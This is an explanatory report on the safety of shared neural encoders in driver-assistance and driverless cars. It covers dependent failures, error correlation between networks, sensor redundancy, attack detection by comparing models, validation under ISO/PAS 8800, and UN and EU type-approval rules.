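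In a car, the main drawback of an adapter is the extra computing time. An adapter changes the features, so the car has to compute them once with the adapter and once without it. *Feature Puzzles* (2026) describes an encoder with 24 blocks of layers and adapters only in the last six. If all blocks take equally long, a car could run the first 18 once and the last six twice, making 30 block runs instead of 24. Four functions with an adapter each would need 42 block runs, compared with 96 for four separate encoders.

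All four functions would still share the first 18 blocks and any weakness in them. These blocks would also become more outdated as vehicles, roads and cameras change. If the company eventually replaced them, it would have to retrain every adapter and head, and the regressions it had avoided in smaller updates could appear in all four functions at once.

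## How much protection do separate models and sensors give back?

Giving every function its own encoder would prevent many of these joint regressions and make it harder for attacks and backdoors to spread. It would also use up much of the computing power that sharing saves, so a carmaker has to decide where separation matters most. Driver monitoring is the strongest candidate for separation, because supervised driving relies on an attentive human as the fallback when the car makes a mistake.

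### When the car and its safeguard fail together

ISO 26262 accounts for the driver through "controllability", which its vocabulary (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) defines as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, its controllability, and how often the car is in a situation where it matters. A drift out of the lane gets a milder rating if most drivers would correct it. They will do so only if they are watching, so the rating of lane centring depends partly on driver monitoring.

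Suppose lane centring makes 1,000 errors in a million situations, and drivers look away 2 per cent of the time when monitoring works and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If monitoring hardly ever fails, about 20 errors happen while the driver is looking away. If half of the lane errors have the same cause as a lasting monitoring failure, the number rises to 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.20, or 110. The test report on lane centring would show 1,000 errors in both cases.

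The harm depends on how long the failure lasts. Glare that disturbs both functions for half a second probably does little extra harm, because a driver who was watching the road a moment earlier is still watching it. A bad update can stop the monitoring alerts for weeks, long enough for drivers to learn that they can use a phone without being warned.

Silent failures are also worse than obvious ones. If the power supply fails, lane centring switches off, and an alarm with its own small battery can alert the driver. But if a shared encoder produces wrong features, both functions that use it keep running and no alarm sounds.

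### Dependent failure analysis, step by step

ISO 26262 has a procedure for finding shared causes, called dependent failure analysis. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes this as a search for single events or causes that could invalidate required independence or freedom from interference. By the definition in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are dependent when r in the joint-miss formula is not zero.

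Dependent failures include both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Freedom from interference excludes only harmful cascading failures, as exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* points out, while independence also excludes harmful common causes. *Independence and Non-interference* (2009) says that independence is particularly necessary between a function and its safety mechanism. Driver monitoring is such a mechanism for lane centring.

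For this pair, the engineers first define the event to prevent, which is the car leaving its lane while the driver is looking away and gets no warning. If the functions share nothing, this takes two separate faults, one in lane centring and one in driver monitoring. The engineers then list everything the functions have in common. *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE, starts with shared resources and counts a shared library only if both the feature and its safety mechanisms use it. A shared encoder would meet that condition. For each shared item, the engineers work out how a fault would reach each function and what could stop it.

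| Shared item | How both functions fail | Kind of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The road network runs too long and delays the gaze network | Cascading | Reserved time for each network |
| Power supply | A voltage drop switches both off | Common cause | A second supply for monitoring and alarm |
| Encoder | A blind spot or backdoor distorts both sets of features | Common cause | Separate encoders |
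| Software update | One release makes both worse | Common cause | Separate releases |
| Low sun | Glare dazzles the road cameras and the driver puts on sunglasses | Common cause | Sensors that do not depend on visible light |

Reserving processor time and memory can give two networks on one chip freedom from interference. Even if a supplier truthfully claims this, the two functions could still fail together for any of the other four reasons.

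The result also depends on how complete the list is. Fault trees trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. *ALFRED* (2021), which uses "no emergency braking" as its example event, describes a method for adding the failures of shared parts, such as a battery or microcontroller, to every function that depends on them. Engineers could treat a shared encoder the same way. The tree for lane centring and driver monitoring would then show that one fault is enough to cause the unwanted event, where the design seemed to require two.

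Low sun may not be on the list, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and a dazzled camera is not broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such limits in working sensors, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. If a different team works on each standard, both can easily overlook a cause that combines glare with a weakness in the monitoring software.

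Companies also have a commercial reason to conclude that their redundant systems are independent. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower integrity level, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. A company that admits its two elements share an encoder could lose this option.

### What each kind of separation removes

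The table compares five ways to separate two functions. Its computing figures use the earlier example, in which an encoder takes nine units of work and a head takes one.

| Separation | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | Errors in one head's own layers | The encoder and everything behind it | 11 units in total |
| Separate encoders | Shared weights, and regressions from retraining them | Training data, labels, processor, power; a pretrained base if both started from it | 20 units in total |
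| Different training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one collection | Scenes that are hard for any network; processor, power | More recordings and labels, or less data for each model |
| Different sensors | Conditions that disturb only one type of sensor | Heat, timing, power, the software that combines them | Extra hardware, calibration and computing |
| Simple non-learned function | Learned blind spots, poisoned data, drift in the weights between updates | Brakes, power, any sensor it shares | Little computing, but it covers few hazards |

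Combining these measures adds protection only if they address different causes. Two encoders that started from the same downloaded model have separate weights but may have the same backdoor. Lane centring and driver monitoring already use different cameras, so separate encoders would probably protect them more than they would protect two functions that use the same front camera. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the shared-camera case as an example of a dependent failure, because a corrupted image could make both networks fail.

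### How often separate networks make the same mistakes

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured how strongly the errors of separate networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects in tiny photographs. The networks in each pair had either the same or different training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights.

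When models shared the same training data, the correlation r was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. With separate data, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, but the second architecture was only the first with one more layer, so a more different design might reduce the correlation more.

The benefit of separate data is also a little uncertain. The networks with separate data were 66 per cent accurate on the photographs, compared with 72 per cent for the others, although the paper says that all of them had the same amount of data. If some networks did have more, the comparison mixes the effect of separate data with the effect of more data.

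The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the letters where both were most confident. For the most uncertain eighth of letters, r was about 0.45 with the same data and 0.27 with separate data. Some of the confident errors may be wrong labels in the test set, since two networks that both read a mislabelled letter correctly would both be counted as wrong. The pattern is still a problem for any safeguard that activates only when a network's confidence is low.

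Adding networks helped much less than it would have if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks separately on the same letters. Each was wrong on about 9 per cent of the test images, and all five were wrong on about 4 per cent. With independent errors, all five would have been wrong on about 6 images in a million.

Different views of the same object worked better. In another test, five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation was 0.24. Each network alone was wrong on 18 to 30 per cent of the digits. All five were wrong on about 3 per cent, compared with the roughly 0.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This test used a different and much smaller dataset, so the change of view may not explain the whole improvement.

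Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train two networks to make independent mistakes, by adding a penalty when one repeated the other's mistake. A moderate penalty reduced r to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. An extreme penalty reduced r to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

If two functions each missed one situation in 1,000, both would miss about 710 situations per million at an r of 0.71, 580 at 0.58 and 241 at 0.24, compared with one if their misses were independent. These figures only indicate the scale, because the networks were tiny and had much higher error rates than would be acceptable in a car. A lane detector and a gaze estimator also have less in common than two networks that read the same letter, so their r is probably lower.

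### Cameras, radar and lidar

The robotaxi supplier Mobileye makes the best-known claim of independent sensing. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone (lidar measures distance with laser light). The production design combines both subsystems in one vehicle. *AV safety demands true redundancy* compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely both are to crash at once. It adds that separate subsystems could cut the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

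The comparison with two phones is fair for faults inside the phones, but both phones would lose service if the mobile network went down. Mobileye says only that its design is "believed to" increase the time between failures, which is a weaker claim than a measurement.

The saving in test data from separate subsystems depends on a very low correlation between their failures. On their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving a perception system safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent subsystems, the number falls to about 52 million, because each is allowed to fail far more often than the whole system. If the correlation is only 0.01, the number rises to about 37 billion.

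Proving that r is low enough takes roughly as much data as the direct test. If the whole system may fail with probability p, each of the two subsystems may fail with probability √p, and r must not be much larger than that. The standard error of a measured correlation near zero is about 1/√N after N observations. Pushing this below √p requires

N ≥ 1/p

which is the same order of magnitude as testing the whole system directly. A developer who wants to save data therefore has to support independence with an argument about how the sensors work.

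There is a good argument that cameras and radar fail under different conditions. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor light and resilient in bad weather, so the glare in NHTSA's Tesla investigation should not affect both. But their review of sensor faults also lists causes that can affect more than one type of sensor. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. Water and dust on the surface can degrade radar, and fog and rain weaken both lidar and cameras. If sensors' clocks are out of sync, their readings can each be correct but describe different moments.

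Possenti and colleagues also released software that injects 94 kinds of fault into recorded camera, lidar and radar data. They demonstrate it with example pictures but do not measure how often perception fails in several channels at once. Researchers could use the software to measure this, but the result would depend on how often they chose to inject each fault. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their own results do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar, so the correlation between real channels remains an open question.

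The choice of statistical model can hide the risk of sensors failing together. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) contrasts the binomial model, which assumes that sensor errors are independent, with the beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence by letting an error probability shared by all sensors vary from scene to scene. If three sensors each err in 1 per cent of scenes, the binomial model predicts that all three err in one scene per million. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two sensors, the beta-binomial model predicts 62 scenes per million.

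Two channels also need a rule for combining their outputs. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both do, but it also brakes for either channel's false detections. If it brakes only when both agree, most needless braking disappears, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash. Many systems instead give less weight to a sensor that seems degraded. Possenti and colleagues note that this can mask a fault without identifying it, so the car may keep driving with one working channel even though its safety argument depends on two.

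### A simple function as the last resort

A non-learned emergency function could measure the gap to the object ahead by radar and apply a fixed rule. A car that closes on a stationary object at speed v and can brake at a rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres. The braking function brakes when the gap falls to this distance plus a margin for delay. This rule has no training data that could be poisoned or weights that an update could spoil.

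It also cannot interpret much of a scene, such as a closed lane or a police officer's signal. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors. The paper's monitor looks for critical errors in position and speed. A speed error of about 3 metres per second matters, for example, because it is the typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. But no single threshold suits every situation, and a monitor that reacts to small errors will also react to noise.

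The simple alternative to a driver-monitoring camera is a sensor in the steering wheel that detects the driver's hands. It works in the dark and when the driver wears sunglasses, and it needs no learned model of a face. However, a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, so the sensor detects only part of what a camera should.

If the driver does not respond to any warning, the car has to stop by itself, and the same failure can affect the stop. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a similar example of dependence, in which a car detects a fault in its steering control and uses its speed control to come to a safe stop. If a faulty encoder no longer detects the lane, a car that relies on it for steering may leave the lane while slowing down. The car could hold its last steering angle, which is reasonable on a straight road but dangerous in a bend.

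### Using disagreement to detect an attack

A car can also check for errors by comparing the outputs of functions that observe the same road. ISO 26262 lists plausibility checks among its methods for detecting software errors, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested one such check at the chip company Qualcomm in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The check compares an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel.

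Two detections match if they have the same label and their areas overlap sufficiently, for example by half. If M is the number of matches, and N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects that the two models report, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg. This simplifies to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match, C is 12/18, or 0.67. An image counts as attacked if its score is below a chosen threshold.

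Chen and colleagues used six detectors and five segmentation models, which gave 30 pairs. They altered 1,000 road images from BDD100K to attack each model in turn, using 40 steps and limiting changes in pixel values to 16 out of 255. The table shows the results of attacking one detector, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 encoder. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Encoder type | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
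|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN detector (target) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Mask R-CNN segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN detector | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN detector | Swin Transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask2Former segmentation | Swin Transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The attack transferred best to the segmentation model with the same type of encoder. Yet similar pairs of models agreed least under attack, which made the attack easiest for the check to detect. Both models in such a pair failed, but they reported different false objects in different places. For instance, the Faster R-CNN detector reported many more false riders and motorcycles than the Mask R-CNN model.

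Chen and colleagues rate each pair by its AUC, the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. The best pairs, with similar designs and ResNet encoders, reached 99.9 per cent. Every pair exceeded 85 per cent, and most exceeded 95. Pairs with different designs did worse, which they attribute to the attack transferring less well between models. That explanation seems incomplete, since a model that the attack fools and one that it doesn't should also disagree. Different designs also agreed less on clean images, which makes an attack harder to detect. Mask2Former, one of the segmentation models, reported too many objects even without an attack.

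These results do not support sharing an encoder, because the paired models had the same type of encoder but separate weights, and the study did not test two heads on one encoder. The car also still needs to know what is on the road after it detects an attack. With two ResNet-50 models, the check detects the attack but neither output is usable. Replacing one of them with a model that has a different encoder makes detection slightly less reliable, but that model keeps more of its accuracy under attack.

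### When both models are wrong in the same way

Comparing the outputs of two models or sensors reveals an error only if the outputs differ. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of two temperature sensors, with a difference of 5 °C or more between their readings treated as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction and the difference stays below 5 °C, the system accepts the wrong temperature. ISO calls this a common mode failure, which is a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same way.

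Chen and colleagues tried to cause common failures in pairs of models. One attack raised both models' losses at once, and another also pushed their outputs to be similar. The table shows the results for one pair.

| Attack | Detection | Segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
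| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack ruined both outputs and still raised the score to more than half its normal value. At the highest reported reward for agreement, the AUC was still 95 per cent. The unaltered scores match those of a pair with different encoder types, so the result may not apply to the similar pairs that did best against simpler attacks.

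A backdoor in a shared encoder, like the one that makes every head report an empty road, could be more effective than this attack. If the heads report no objects, the consistency score is 0/0. A designer would probably count that as agreement, because a road that really is empty produces the same score.

The score, C, can also miss a small but dangerous error. Suppose both models correctly report the same 20 objects, and an attack then removes one cyclist from the detector's output. C falls only from 1 to 38/39, or 0.97. The attacks in the study disrupted the whole image, which is much easier to notice, and the weaker ones were harder to detect.

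Chen and colleagues do not report how often the check would raise a false alarm in a car. They note that a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images and a threshold of 0.2 would miss attacked ones, and leave the choice to the designer. They give a detection rate of 99.9 per cent for one of the best pairs, but not the false alarm rate that goes with it. Even if only one clean frame in 1,000 fell below the threshold, a camera running at 30 frames a second would trigger a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Requiring several low scores in a row would reduce false alarms, but not those that occur because the models disagree about the same object, such as a parked lorry, in every frame.

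The researchers also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign altered to fool the detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the check comparing the two logged an attack. The software did not pass the alert on to the driving functions, so the test does not show what a car should do next. Together the two models took up 350 megabytes and ran at 20 frames per second. A car that already runs both would only have to add the comparison.

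The method does not work for lane centring and driver monitoring. One measures the car's position in the lane and the other measures where the driver is looking, so both can be wrong without contradicting each other. To check the cabin camera, a carmaker needs a second measurement of the driver, such as whether their hands are on the wheel or how they respond to a prompt.

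## What must be validated before a shared model is released or updated?

Checks in the car can catch some of a shared model's errors, but before release its makers have to decide whether the model is good enough for every function that uses it. They cannot decide this from a single accuracy figure, because each function has its own hazards, operating conditions, tolerable error and fallback.

### One pedestrian detector, three functions

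Suppose a detector gives every possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and each function reacts only to scores above its own threshold. The thresholds and rates in the table are invented.

| | Emergency braking | Supervised steering | Driverless driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most troublesome error | Full braking for nothing | An error the driver notices too late | A missed pedestrian |
| Operating conditions | Almost any road | Roads where the driver switches it on | An area the company has chosen |
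| Fallback | The driver, who is already driving | The driver, if attentive | None outside the automated system |
| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrians missed | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| False detections per 1,000 km | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

Emergency braking needs a high detection threshold because unnecessary full braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. A system that misses a tenth of pedestrians still helps with the rest, and the driver remains in charge. A driverless car with that miss rate would soon hit someone. Its designers would rather accept a false detection every 20 km and have the car slow gently until later frames show nobody is there.

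All three functions have the same average precision because that score summarises the detector's performance over all thresholds. A test report that gives only this score does not show whether the detector is safe enough for any of them.

The functions also need to detect people at different distances. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, while one that brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres, not counting any delay. A pedestrian who is 120 pixels tall at 12 metres is only 30 pixels tall at 48 metres. A detector that is excellent for emergency braking can therefore be poor for a car that is supposed to slow down smoothly.

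Labelled recordings made for one function can be reused for another if the camera is the same. If engineers have kept the detector's raw scores, they can recalculate how many objects it misses at a threshold of 0.3 without new recordings. However, clips collected for emergency braking may contain too few distant pedestrians to test a function that must detect them.

Crash records from cars with supervising drivers are a poor guide to how safe the same model would be in driverless cars. A detector with a 3 per cent miss rate misses 30,000 pedestrians in a million encounters. If supervising drivers fail to react to one in 1,000 of these, the cars hit 30 people. Driverless cars with the same detector and threshold would have no driver to respond to the other 29,970 misses.

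A failure in one use of the model is also stronger evidence about other uses than a pass is. If the detector misses people with umbrellas in an emergency-braking test, the driverless team should assume that its own system has the same problem until its tests show otherwise. A pass would be weaker evidence for the driverless team, since the emergency-braking team may have tested only at short range.

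### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the closest thing to a common method for this validation. It is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It adapts ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448, which covers the limits of systems that work as designed.

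ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to those vehicle-level standards. It sets no detailed requirements for reducing risk to an acceptable level, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Companies must instead argue for each project that the risk is acceptable. This argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

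In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins (2025) uses the example of a network that detects stop signs for an autonomous vehicle. An analysis under ISO 26262 first limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers then derive three requirements from this limit, the number of signs the car will meet, its frame rate and its braking distance. The network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, very rarely report a sign that does not exist, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

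If the 95 per cent requirement is an average over all frames, a network can meet it by detecting 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never detecting the other five. The car would then run one stop sign in twenty. A network that detects every sign in 95 per cent of its frames also meets the requirement but misses practically no signs, because a car travelling at 50 km/h and recording 30 frames a second captures about 170 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres. Engineers therefore have to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

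Hawkins combines the three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the network must reach across varying rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and sign damage. He cautions that engineers must understand how this score reflects each requirement. For example, the score measures how well two boxes overlap in the image, so someone must show that reaching 0.90 also ensures the 1.2-metre limit on the road is met.

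Thorough testing quickly becomes impractical because it requires so much data. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, and asks for samples of every viable combination. That makes up to 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, or about 74,000 for the 43 types in the example. The example's dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, and the engineers in the example fill gaps with synthetic images, but the quality of synthetic rain depends on the program that generates it.

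People who did not develop the network then assemble a separate set of images to verify it, with extra examples of extreme and combined conditions. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. If that is not enough, one option is to limit the vehicle to thinner fog. If robotaxis and emergency braking in private cars both used this network, the limit would be easy to apply only to the robotaxis. Their operator can keep them off the road in thick fog, but private drivers expect emergency braking to work wherever they are.

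In Hawkins's example, the engineers save time and cost by starting from the weights of a perception network that previously ran in an autonomous truck. Hawkins considers this justified because the two vehicles encounter similar driving scenes. The finished network still has to pass all the tests above. Some of the verification images combine conditions that experts consider especially hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The truck's developers could probably suggest more such cases from experience.

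None of these standards seems to have a procedure for one model that serves several functions. ISO/PAS 8800 is open to any vehicle function, but none of its clause headings mentions such reuse, and Hawkins covers only one function. ISO 26262 comes closest. It lets a supplier develop a component on stated assumptions about its later use, requires the carmaker to check those assumptions, and includes a dependent failure analysis that should reveal a shared encoder. ISO 21448 covers emergency interventions and automation from Level 1 to Level 5, so it applies to all three functions in the pedestrian example, but it addresses the limits of each intended function.

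### From one function to all of them

A carmaker can extend the same method to a shared model. Suppose it retrains an encoder so that the car detects pedestrians better at night. The engineers first list every function that uses the encoder, directly or indirectly. Headlights that dim for oncoming cars may rely on the same detector to find those cars, and the program that labels the company's training clips may contain a copy of the encoder. The engineers also list driver monitoring if its model started from the same pretrained base, even if its weights have changed since.

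They then write requirements for each function, based on that function's hazards. The requirements can be loose for the headlights but have to be strict for driverless driving. Each requirement should state the threshold, distances, weather and fallback it assumes, because a later change to any of these can invalidate the evidence.

Next, the engineers identify which functions on the list the change affects. A new encoder affects every head that uses it. If they retrain only one head and leave the encoder frozen, they can run the old and new software on the same stored images and check that all the other outputs are numerically identical. This check takes little effort, and any difference means the change reached further than intended.

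Each affected head then needs a test on difficult subsets, such as children at dusk or drivers wearing sunglasses. If a good model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each subset through bad luck, a company that tests 40 subsets should expect about two failures. Repeating a failed test until the model passes would defeat the test's purpose. If the engineers add the images the model got wrong to the training data, they need new images for the next test.

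Measuring joint failures requires recordings in which all the relevant cameras ran at the same time. Deliberately testing hard scenes reduces the number of recordings needed. In the earlier example, each function missed 5 per cent of the time in 2 per cent of scenes and never in the rest. Producing ten joint misses would take, on average, about 4,000 hard scenes or 200,000 scenes chosen at random. But engineers can only choose conditions they already know are hard.

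Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests of the AI component alone and in the integrated system, followed by validation in the surrounding vehicle system. Engineers must also assess how the car's computer differs from the one used in development, because companies often store a network's weights with fewer digits to make it run faster in the car, which slightly changes its outputs. Whole-vehicle tests are needed because the planner can respond badly to a correct detection, as when Waymo's car detected the flood in San Antonio and drove on.

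### How far test driving can go

A carmaker could also try to prove safety by driving. Suppose serious events happen at random at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

A rate is implausible at the 95 per cent level if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

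λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show a rate below one event per 100 million km, a company therefore has to drive about 300 million km without an event. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company needs about 470 million km in total.

A car that meets the target can still fail this test. If its true rate is exactly one event per 100 million km, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 million km without an event. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one event per 1.3 billion km, which is 13 times better than the target.

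The formula assumes that the software, roads and weather stay representative and that events are independent. Three hundred million kilometres of motorway driving provide little evidence about city streets, and when events are correlated across a fleet, each kilometre provides less information than the formula assumes. For a shared model, only kilometres driven with a function active count towards validating that function.

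Counting encounters is often more practical. If a detector misses none of 30,000 varied pedestrians, its miss rate is probably below one in 10,000. By the same rule, if it has no misses in 300 clips from a difficult subset, its miss rate on that subset is probably no more than 1 per cent.

### What an update leaves standing

A new version starts with no kilometres of its own. Assuming the 3,871 cars in Waymo's construction-zone recall each drove 250 km a day, they would need about ten months to cover 300 million km. Waymo repaired the construction-zone fault in every driverless car within six weeks of the Bay Area events. If every update had to cover 300 million km before release, known faults would stay on the road for most of a year.

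The opposite policy, in which a new version inherits the old one's whole record, does not account for the risk of regressions. A company can take a middle way by replaying stored recordings. Suppose it has kept the sensor data from 10 million of its 300 million event-free kilometres. It runs the new version on these data and reviews only the 500 places where the output differs in a way that could matter. If none of these differences would have led to an event, the bound for the new version is 3 events per 10 million km, which is 30 times weaker than the old version's.

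Replay works better for perception than for planning. A recording shows what the cameras saw while the old version was steering. If the new version would have braked earlier or taken another lane, the recording does not show what would have happened next, so engineers need a simulator.

To use the other 290 million km, the company has to judge how similar the two versions are. If it counts each old kilometre as a tenth of a new one, 300 million become 30 million, which gives a bound of one event per 10 million km. No test determines this weight. An auditor could reasonably accept a high weight if the company made a small change to one head, and a weight near zero if it retrained the encoder.

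The table gives a rough idea of which evidence usually survives. Each row assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Change | Usually survives | Needs renewal |
|---|---|---|
| New map or weather limit | Results for every head | Vehicle tests on the affected roads |
| New threshold for one function | The detector's raw scores | That function's error rates and vehicle tests |
| One head retrained, encoder frozen | Results for the other heads, if their outputs are identical | That head, its joint misses with other functions, vehicle tests |
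| Encoder retrained | Requirements, recordings and labels | Every head, all joint misses, vehicle tests |
| New camera | Hazard analysis and most requirements | Recordings from that camera, then everything for a retrained encoder |

ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and another on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. A shared encoder may have several such arguments, one for each function that uses it, and an update can invalidate one while the others remain valid.

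### UN rules for assistance and updates

The law mostly applies to vehicles and their systems. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a national authority approves a vehicle type, and other members that apply the same regulation accept the approval. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Under both, the authority checks the manufacturer's management system as well as the vehicle type.

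Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, so in principle it should cover a tampered encoder. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to determine whether an update affects an approved system and how the updated system depends on others. Of these rules, Regulation 156 comes closest to requiring engineers to trace the effects of a change in a shared encoder.

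*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems that both steer and control speed. Cars count as one vehicle type if they do not differ in essentials such as the design of the assistance system or features that strongly influence its performance. A carmaker may install the same encoder in types with different cameras, so one encoder can be part of several approvals. One approval can also cover several functions, because a car without some of the optional features still belongs to the same type.

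Applicants must document the basic design of the system and how it connects to other vehicle systems. An authority could use this documentation to ask whether emergency braking or driver monitoring depends on the same encoder. The assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring by the manufacturer once the cars are in use.

Regulation 171 defines detection range as the distance at which the system reliably recognises an object, allowing for sensor wear over the vehicle's lifetime. A company that tests only new cameras would overstate this distance.

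The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, and must stop if the driver ignores its warnings. If the steering and the check that safeguards it use the same encoder, a single approval has to cover both. According to the regulation, current monitoring detects only physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about something else.

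A software identification number links each approval to the software relevant to it. An automated lane-keeping system needs its own approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). If it shares an encoder with a Level 2 system, replacing that encoder changes the software relevant to both systems' approvals. If the manufacturer traces the change only to the function that prompted it, the authority responsible for the other approval may not learn of it.

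Regulation 171 defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is switched on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar protection. The 25,900 incidents of needless braking in NHTSA's Tesla investigation involved no crashes, so none would have met this definition. They could still count as "occurrences", the regulation's broader term, which includes any safety-related event.

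GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted amendments to all four regulations in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents. The changes to Regulations 155 and 156 concern software identification and updates, and those to Regulation 171 concern continued compliance. As of December 2026, the amendments were not yet law.

### New rules for driverless cars

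Regulation 157, the first UN regulation for an automated driving system, covers only automated lane keeping. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for a general regulation on automated driving systems, Regulation 185, and for a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China backed the parallel rules, which do not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. Neither Regulation 185 nor the parallel rules cover driver assistance.

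Regulation 185 is still a draft in December 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the expected start about a month after the June vote, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible.

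The regulation will cover automated driving systems in motor vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will have to prove that their simulations and other test methods are credible, and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

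One advantage of this approach for a shared model is that an auditor can ask how the company looked for weaknesses that a fixed set of track tests could easily miss, such as those that appear only in smoke or low sun. But the result depends on the auditor's skill and on what the company discloses. An auditor who does not ask which other products use the encoder may never learn of a flaw found in one of them.

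### The EU, the United States and China

The EU incorporates UN regulations into its own system, either as type-approval requirements or as alternatives to EU law, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal. It already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets out how authorities approve a vehicle type with regard to its automated driving system, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) revised these rules in March 2026.

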